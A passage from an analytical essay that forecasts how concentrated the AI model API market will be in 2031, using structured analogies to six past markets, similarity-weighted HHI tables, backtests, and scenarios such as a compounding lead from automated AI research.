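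Lovallo gives more detail in the McKinsey podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*. The reference class had 40 films, and the average error was 25% when the model included the ratings as well as the usual data, such as the budget. A studio head told Lovallo that his forecasts were off by 100%, but his example was a film that he expects to make $100 million and makes $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of 50% of the forecast. Lovallo's method would therefore have halved the error, which fits the published result. The studio head usually compared a new film with one earlier film, and never more than two. He still turned down a free trial, because he didn't want evidence that he should have made different films.

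The conflict and film studies differ on whether to use one case or many, perhaps because they had different numbers of good cases. Any single film can flop through bad luck, but averaging dozens of close matches cancels most of that luck. An expert who can think of three analogies for a dam dispute may find that only one is good, in which case averaging it with the others makes the forecast worse.

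Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015) later found a smaller benefit in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*. Structured analogies were 8.4% more accurate than unaided judgment for events such as conflicts and epidemics. Green and Armstrong found a relative gain of 44%, from 32% to 46%, although the two studies may not measure accuracy in the same way.

All of these methods depend on finding the right analogies. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, gave 199 people and eight language models two business problems and two stories that might help solve them. Even with a hint that one of the stories could help, people found only 20% to 40% of the valid matches, but 70% to 75% of the matches they made were right. The models found nearly all the valid matches but also proposed more false ones, often with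 convincing explanations. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge better. The study suggests using a model to collect candidate industries and having people check whether each fits.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists often have several forecasts of the same thing, such as next year's inflation, and a record of how accurate each source has been. In practice, a plain average of the forecasts is often more accurate than one that weights each source by its record, even though the weighted average seems like it should be better. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

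Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained most of the puzzle in 2009 by the difficulty of estimating the weights. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors, typically 10 points for one and 12 for the other. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is

12² / (10² + 12²) = 144 / 244 = 0.59

With the best weight, the combined forecast has an error variance of 59, compared with 61 for equal weights. If the forecaster misjudges the best weight, the variance rises by 244 times the square of the mistake, so a mistake of 0.2 adds 9.8, for a total of about 69. The forecaster has to know the best weight to within 0.09 to do better than a plain average, and a short record is rarely enough to estimate it that precisely.

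This is a good reason to weight past industries fairly evenly, but only those that are reasonable guides to the outcome. Giving the ping-pong ball industry the same weight as cloud computing would make a forecast of AI worse.

### From films to industries

Industries are much harder to forecast than films. A studio releases several films a year and knows within weeks how each one did, while the structure of an industry takes decades to settle. People can also judge from a summary whether two films are alike, but they can't tell from a product description whether its customers are locked in or how much research it takes to compete.

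*The Outside View's Domain*, an essay on a discussion forum, makes fun of people who ignore differences between the cases they compare. In it, Plato argues that since waking comes from sleeping, life must come from death. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of rejecting the outside view.

To check how well past industries predict one another, the table shows a prediction of the leader's share at about ten years in each of the four computing markets, based on the average of the other three.

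| Market | Average of the other three | Actual share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop operating systems | 48% | 90% | 42 points |
| Web search | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| Cloud computing | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
| Mainframes | 55% | 67% | 12 points |

The average error is 27 points. Four cases are too few to show whether similarity weights would do better, but they show that a forecast of the leader's share in AI needs a wide range. The accuracy figures from the experiments don't justify narrowing that range.

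Two findings probably carry over to forecasts of AI industry concentration, because neither depends on what is being forecast. People forecast better when they think of several cases before making up their minds, and a fixed rule uses their analogies more consistently than their own judgment does.

### Choosing the analogy after the conclusion

Green and Armstrong suspect that people usually look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's approval of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Officials judged the British port of Milford Haven to be the most comparable site and looked no further, although it hadn't been operating long enough to show it was safe. In February 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

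Similarity ratings don't prevent this, because a forecaster can adjust them. In the two-case example, lowering cloud computing from 8 to 6 and raising operating systems from 2 to 4 moves the forecast from 50% to 60%. Nobody could prove either pair of ratings wrong.

The remedy is to write down every choice that could change the answer before calculating it: the list of industries, the features and how to score them, the rule for turning scores into weights, and the outcome to be forecast. Lovallo advises getting the whole team, including the most senior decision-maker, to agree on the cases before anyone sees the result. Otherwise a boss who dislikes the answer can send the team back to find different cases.

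Forecasters can't fully avoid knowing the outcome when they score famous industries, since anyone who scores web search already knows that Google won. They can reduce the resulting bias by scoring facts that don't depend on who won, such as how long a typical customer takes to change supplier. If they score overall similarity instead, the question of how much AI is like search will tend to make them think about Google's monopoly. They should also score AI first and publish all the scores, so that others can change them and see how much the forecast moves.

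### Counting the same evidence twice

Of the six industries in the case record, only pharmaceuticals developed separately. The other five (mainframes, operating systems, web search, cloud computing and internet access) influenced one another, so the record does not contain six independent cases. IBM chose MS-DOS for its personal computer, which gave Microsoft its position in operating systems. Microsoft's server software later helped it in cloud computing, and Google covered its cloud losses with money from search advertising. AOL promoted Internet Explorer in return for a place on the Windows desktop, and then bought Netscape.

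Statisticians adjust for this with the effective number of independent cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between cases. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each is a copy of the others. Nobody can measure ρ for five computing industries, but a guess of 0.4 gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 1.9. Adding one for pharmaceuticals brings the total to about 3.

If leaders' shares have a standard deviation of 20 points across markets, the average of six independent cases has a standard error of 20/√6, or about 8 points. If the six cases overlap so much that they are only as informative as three independent ones, the standard error is about 12 points, and a forecaster who treats all six as independent will be too confident.

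Double counting can also shift the forecast. The equally weighted average of the figures for mainframes (67%), desktop operating systems (90%) and cloud computing (40%) is 66%. A forecaster who thinks the first two are largely one story about IBM can average them first, which gives 78.5%, and then average that with cloud computing, which gives 59%.

The link between cloud computing and AI is closer still, because some of the same companies compete in both. Google's money helps explain both why cloud computing has three large firms and why Google can afford to build frontier models. A forecaster who raises Google's chances in AI because it is rich, and again because it survived in cloud computing, counts the same money twice.

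More cases would help if they came from outside computing. Collecting them takes less time than people expect. In 2004, according to McKinsey Quarterly, former special forces officer Kalev Sepp took little more than 36 hours to put together a set of 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns for the US military in Iraq.

### Finding the feature that limits the number of firms

A forecaster who scores features could add up the scores. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that predictions giving every feature the same weight usually beat expert judgment, for example in forecasting how graduate students would do from their grades and test scores. Adding makes sense there because good grades can make up for a weak test score.

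Several features that favor competition don't always make up for one that favors concentration. In the 1990s, Windows kept at least 95% of the PC operating system market because too few programs ran on its rivals. Several companies could afford to develop an operating system, as IBM did with OS/2. Buyers could get a PC from dozens of manufacturers, and rivals could copy much of what Windows did, but none of this could make up for the shortage of programs. Someone who counted features might have expected several sellers.

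A better method is to ask how many firms each feature would allow on its own and use the smallest number. If development costs leave room for five firms and network effects leave room for one, the market holds one, so averaging the two limits to get three is meaningless.

Separate submarkets, as in pharmaceuticals, increase the number of firms. Switching costs mainly preserve existing market shares, so they don't directly raise or lower that number.

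A forecaster can find the limiting feature by imagining a change to one feature at a time and asking whether the number of firms would change. Halving the cost of writing an operating system would have done little for IBM, but making every Windows program run perfectly on OS/2 might have changed the market. That is why IBM tried to make Windows programs run on OS/2.

The feature that limits the number of firms should get most of the weight in the similarity scores. If the cost of research limits the number of frontier AI firms, cloud computing is a better guide than Windows, even if a chatbot with an app directory looks like an operating system. If models start to learn from every customer's work and use what they learn to serve all customers, web search would deserve more weight than it does now.

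## A worked forecast for 2031 from the six cases

The forecast starts by scoring six past markets on six features. A score of 1 means the feature was about as strong as in the case where it was strongest, 0 means it was weak or absent, and 0.5 is in between. The scores are judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones, but the outcomes used later are data from the case records.

Incumbents control distribution when companies established in a neighboring market decide how a product reaches its customers, as cable companies did with broadband.

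| Market | Fixed cost relative to market | Imitability | Data feedback | Indirect network effects | Switching costs | Incumbents' control of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prescription drugs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Web search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop operating systems | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mainframes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
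| Internet access | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AI model APIs, 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Search gets a 1 for data feedback because none of the other five markets had a stronger feedback loop, although experiments found the one in search weak. Drugs get a 0 for fixed cost because developing one new drug costs a few billion dollars in a market worth more than a trillion. Mainframes get a 1 for distribution because IBM already sold punched-card machines to many of the offices that bought its first computers.

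### Scoring AI

**Fixed cost** scores 1. Menlo Ventures estimates that each dollar spent on developing models in 2026 brings in $1.70 of revenue, so development costs 59 cents per dollar of revenue. That compares with 21 cents for large drug companies and 39 to 50 cents for IBM during System/360.

**Imitability** is scored at 0.5 because followers copy a lot but not everything. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improve most in the skills where they trail competitors, yet keep their relative strengths. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same capability, so some know-how evidently stays inside companies. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model scored 51 on a widely used index, against 60 for the leader, according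 to FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026).

**Data feedback** scores 0 because the leading labs, by default, don't train on what customers send through their APIs. Narayanan and Kapur call a feedback loop built on customers' data "as-yet-unrealized", though they warn that a single willing customer in each industry could start one.

**Indirect network effects: 0.** OpenAI's earlier app marketplace, the GPT Store, failed, and Narayanan and Kapur think the market for Claude plug-ins is too thin to keep anyone from leaving. OpenAI's new platform is only months old, and most of its effect would be on subscriptions.

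**Switching costs** score 0.5. Developers can change models easily, but few had switched vendors completely by mid-2025, and agents built into a company's work are harder to replace.

**Incumbents' control of distribution** gets a 0.5. Microsoft and Google can bundle AI with their office software, but developers choose a model by name, and Anthropic reached first place without owning a cloud.

### Three forecasts from six outcomes

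The AI market will be nine to eleven years old at the end of 2031, so the forecast uses outcomes from about the tenth year of each market where a figure exists. The internet access figure is from year five, and the drug figures are from 2025.

| Market | Date | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Late 2016 | 40% | 1,780 |
| Prescription drugs, whole industry | 2025 | 5% | 280 |
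| Prescription drugs, GLP-1 class only | 2025 | 54% | 5,030 |
| Web search | 2005 | 36% | 2,420 |
| Desktop operating systems | 1991 | 90% | 8,100 |
| Mainframes | 1961 | 67% | 4,400 |
| Internet access | 2000 | 44% | 2,020 |

Most of the HHI figures are minimums because the smaller firms' shares are unknown, so the forecasts built on them are slightly low.

The similarity of a past market to AI is

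similarity = 1 − (sum of the six differences in score) / 6

Cloud computing differs from AI only in switching costs, by 0.5, so its similarity is 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.92. Mainframes get 0.83, drugs 0.75, internet access 0.67, and search and desktop operating systems 0.58 each. Each case's weight is its similarity divided by the total, 4.33.

| Rule | Leader's share, using all drugs | HHI, using all drugs | Leader's share, using GLP-1 drugs | HHI, using GLP-1 drugs |
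|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest case (cloud) | 40% | 1,780 | 40% | 1,780 |
| Equal weights | 47% | 3,170 | 55% | 3,960 |
| Similarity weights | 46% | 3,000 | 54% | 3,820 |

Similarity weights barely differ from equal weights, because even the least similar case gets more than half the weight of the most similar one. Fixed cost seems to be what limits the number of frontier AI firms, so it should arguably count for more. But counting it three times in the similarity formula raises the forecast for all drugs only to 48% and 3,150.

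The definition of the drug market matters more. Defining it as the GLP-1 class instead of the whole industry adds about eight percentage points to the leader's share and about 800 points to the HHI, although the feature scores stay the same.

### How well the method predicts the past

Each past market can be predicted from the other five in the same way, using the whole drug industry. The table shows the leader's predicted share under each rule.

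| Market | Actual share | Closest case | Equal weights | Similarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 40% | 67% | 48% | 51% |
| Prescription drugs | 5% | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Web search | 36% | 5% | 49% | 44% |
| Desktop operating systems | 90% | 40% | 38% | 39% |
| Mainframes | 67% | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| Internet access | 44% | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Average error | | 36 points | 25 points | 24 points |

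Using only the closest case gives the largest errors. The two averaging rules do better mainly because they predict a share between 38% and 55% for every market, which is a safe guess when the true share could be anything. Similarity weights beat equal weights by one point, so the feature scores added almost nothing. The HHI errors are just as discouraging, at about 2,900 points for the closest case, 2,500 for equal weights and 2,300 for similarity weights. Using GLP-1 drugs in place of the whole drug industry lowers the average errors in the leader's share to 24, 19 and 18 points, in the same order.

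Cloud computing and mainframes show why better weights wouldn't help much. Their scores differ by half a point on one feature, but the leader's market share was 40% in cloud computing and 67% in mainframes. Either luck or something outside the table caused that difference.

Every rule makes its largest error on desktop operating systems. Microsoft's share came from an indirect network effect that no other case had, so the other five cases gave no basis for predicting it. The same kind of error is likely if AI has a strong feature that no past market shares.

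### Changing one AI score at a time

The next table changes one of AI's scores and recalculates the forecast, using similarity weights and the whole drug industry.

| Change to AI's score | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 46% | 3,000 |
| Data feedback from 0 to 0.5 | 45% | 2,950 |
| Data feedback from 0 to 1 | 45% | 2,900 |
| Switching costs from 0.5 to 0 | 44% | 2,850 |
| Switching costs from 0.5 to 1 | 48% | 3,180 |
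| Imitability from 0.5 to 0 | 48% | 3,190 |
| Imitability from 0.5 to 1 | 46% | 2,940 |

Switching costs affect the forecast most. Moving their score from one end of the scale to the other adds about 4 points to the leader's share and about 330 to the HHI, compared with 250 HHI points for imitability and 100 for data feedback. These changes are small next to an average test error of 24 points, so forecasters who disagree about one score should still get similar results.

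In the table, stronger data feedback lowers the leader's share, although it should favor one firm. This happens because stronger feedback makes AI more like web search, and the ten-year rule takes Google's share of searches from 2005, just before the market tipped. Google had 36% that year and 80% in 2009. With the 2009 figure, the forecast without data feedback is a leader's share of 52% and an HHI of 3,530, and a full loop raises these to 54% and 3,710. A forecaster who thinks AI might learn from its customers' work should use the 2009 figure.

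### Today's market as a starting point

The leading firm already has 55% of enterprise API spending, and the HHI is about 4,070. This concentration is the most useful single fact for a forecast, but using it alone would mean assuming that shares stop moving.

The case records include three young markets with figures four years apart. The leader's share rose by 13 points in cloud computing between 2012 and 2016, by 44 points in search between 2005 and 2009, and by 12 points in phone operating systems between 2012 and 2016. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 23 points on average, almost exactly the error of the six-case method. Because the two errors are nearly equal, each method gets half the weight.

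For the six-case half, the forecast takes the midpoint between the two drug-market definitions, 50% and 3,400. AI is more like the GLP-1 class today, since a few labs lead in almost everything, but it could divide into separate markets by 2031. The combined forecast is

Leader's share: (55 + 50) / 2 ≈ 53%

HHI: (4,070 + 3,400) / 2 ≈ 3,700

An HHI of 3,700 is equivalent to a market of 2.7 equal-sized firms. If the errors in the two halves are independent and about 23 points each, their average should be off by about 16 points. That gives the leader's share a little better than an even chance of falling between 37% and 69%. The errors probably aren't fully independent, which would widen that range.

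Most likely, two firms will be above the 10% threshold (perhaps 40%). The next most likely count is three (30%), and Google needs to gain only a point or so to be the third. The remaining 30% covers none, one, and four or more.

Other ways of measuring the AI market give starting points far from 4,070. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the HHI for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose to 13%. DeepSeek's share fits worldwide use better than spending, since all open-weight models together receive 4% of American enterprise spending. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but American agencies now treat an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

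*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, counts the frontier models each developer released and gets an HHI of about 490 for 2025. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead counts business relationships between companies and finds 27.6 effective firms, equivalent to an HHI of about 360, but notes that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. A forecast based on either figure would predict a fragmented market in 2031, but it would describe activity rather than revenue.

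### A lead that compounds

Several possible futures resemble none of the six cases. In the one that worries people most, AI does the work of AI researchers, the lab with the best models improves them fastest, and its lead keeps growing.

Part of this has already happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in 2026, and that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It also reports that frontier companies expect an early advantage to become a lasting lead once models help build their successors.

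Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when the process would sustain itself, meaning that progress would speed up even if labs added no staff or computing power. Better models raise research effort, research effort raises the efficiency of algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. The process accelerates if the product of three responses is more than 1:

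(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from better models) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The middle response therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point better on the index has to make the lab's research more than about 15% more productive.

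Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a model from early 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to engineers was close to nothing. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Self-reports like these are probably too high, so the true figure may be lower still. But Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, and their calculation leaves open that it could pass 15% soon.

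They also note that it might not, because labs may run short of computing power for experiments or automated improvements to algorithms may run into diminishing returns. The opposing case rests partly on how many researchers AI could supply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands.

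Faster progress would widen the gap between labs even if the followers stayed the same number of months behind. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a lab six months behind needs √3, or 1.7, times as much computing power to match the leader. If progress were three times as fast, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year, and the same lab would need √27, or 5.2, times as much. Customers who pay for the best model would notice the larger gap much more.

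### Why a runaway lead may not happen

Narayanan and Kapur expect the frontier to stay competitive and call a runaway lead highly implausible. They point out that at least three companies have kept close pace with one another through every major change in training methods, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* supports this with data on prices and benchmarks. The number of developers offering the best model at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically held such a position for only a few months.

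This argument is good for the past three years but weaker for a period of automated research. Methods have spread partly through people who published their work or changed employers, and AI agents working inside a lab do neither. A leader could also keep its best model for its own research, so rivals could not distill it. The OECD itself lists lasting leadership through cumulative learning among the risks in the model market.

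The strongest reason for doubt is that several labs are automating research at once. If the 15% threshold is real, the leaders are likely to cross it within months of each other, and who pulled ahead would then depend on computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* attributes most frontier progress to computing power rather than to methods that only one developer knows. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX can all get a great deal of computing power.

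Forecasters have estimated how likely the acceleration is, but not who would benefit from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked participants in August 2025 how likely it was that, by 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with strong track records).

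Both groups have tended to underestimate AI. In a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Allowing for that record and for two more years, a 30% chance of such an acceleration by the end of 2031 seems reasonable. Other labs would be accelerating too, so suppose the chance that it leaves a single lab far ahead is one in three. The chance of a runaway lead is then 10%. Both inputs are guesses, and a reader who expects labs to accelerate equally would make the second much lower.

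### Models that build models for everyone

Amodei raised the opposite possibility in his interview with Patel, that AI models able to build new models could leave no firm with an advantage. If that made AI models a commodity, he thinks every other industry would also lose its protection from competition, so AI labs would be no worse off than other firms.

He also places it well after the arrival of AI systems that match a country of geniuses. It would affect the forecast only if, before 2031, automated research worked and the results leaked out faster than the leaders could use them. Computing power is the obstacle here too, because a company with a model that can do research still needs chips to run the experiments. The forecast assigns this future a 3% probability.

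### Government control

Governments could take over frontier development, merge the leading labs into one project, or use licenses to control who may sell what. Market shares would then depend on government permission rather than customer demand. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed an 11% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most human intellectual work, will be developed by a group that is part of a government project. That estimate combined forecasts from 97 people.

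Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration intervened more in response to Anthropic's Mythos model than its earlier hands-off stance had suggested. Most such intervention would leave private companies selling models, and a government project could exist alongside a normal commercial market. The chance that the state controls enterprise API sales by 2031 is therefore lower than 11%, with 5% as a rough guess.

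No one HHI value describes this future well, because a single national project would be a monopoly, but licenses for the current leaders might keep market shares roughly where they are.

### The forecast with all four futures

| Future | Probability | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the past cases | 82% | 53% | 3,700 |
| One lab's lead compounds | 10% | 85% | 7,300 |
| No firm keeps an advantage | 3% | 15% | 800 |
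| Government control | 5% | No estimate | No estimate |

Averaged over the first three rows, the leader's share is 55% and the HHI is about 4,000, both nearly the same as today's. The match is a coincidence, since concentration falls a little in the ordinary case and a small chance of a near-monopoly raises the averages again. Planners should look at the individual rows, because a market with one dominant firm calls for different plans from one with two or three strong firms.

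Raising the probability of a runaway lead from 10% to 20%, and lowering that of the ordinary future by the same amount, raises the average HHI to about 4,400. This changes the average more than moving any one of the three AI scores across its whole range, especially since today's shares make up half of the ordinary forecast. People who agree on every fact about the six industries can still make different forecasts, mostly because they disagree about this probability.

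The forecast could also fail if the API market shrinks. Narayanan and Kapur cite the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that frontier labs will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products. Amodei expects APIs to last, because new capabilities keep creating uses that nobody has yet built a product for.

### Published forecasts

A market with Amodei's "three, maybe four" firms would have an HHI of 3,333 with three equal firms and 2,500 with four. Firms are rarely equal in size, so three firms with a clear leader is close to what we should normally expect.

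*Dream machine* (2026), a book on the creative industries, predicts a more fragmented market. By 2031, it expects the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have weakened and the market to look like cloud computing in 2024, which had an HHI of roughly 1,400 to 1,600. The reasons include open-weight models and the better legal protection that suppliers of models trained on licensed data can offer companies. The author is less confident in this prediction than in any other in the book. Open-weight models have gained users so far, but they still receive only 4% of spending.

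Forecasting platforms mostly ask about the number of labs. In *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users this question, and the estimate a few weeks before the deadline was six. Even with six frontier labs, only two might have more than 10% of the spending.

Metaculus users have become less confident about new AI labs. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) covers labs that become leaders within two years of their founding.

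| New leading labs before 2030 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 40.1% | 49.8% |
| 2 or 3 | 45.2% | 32.9% |

The June figures come from a later copy of the same Metaculus question. A forecast of fewer newcomers is consistent with high fixed costs limiting the number of firms in the market, though a new lab could reach the frontier and still sell little through an API.

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) stood at 3% in July 2025, with a range of 1% to 14% among 58 forecasters. It had risen to 6% by November, according to the list of related questions on will_aldred's (2024) question about military power. These forecasts don't contradict a 10% chance of one company taking 85% of API sales, because dominating the world economy is a far higher bar.

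Even shorter-term forecasts can quickly prove wrong in this market. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked how far ahead of Anthropic OpenAI would be in April 2026 among American businesses that pay for AI through Ramp. OpenAI had led by 24 percentage points in April 2025, but by October 2026 Anthropic was ahead by four.
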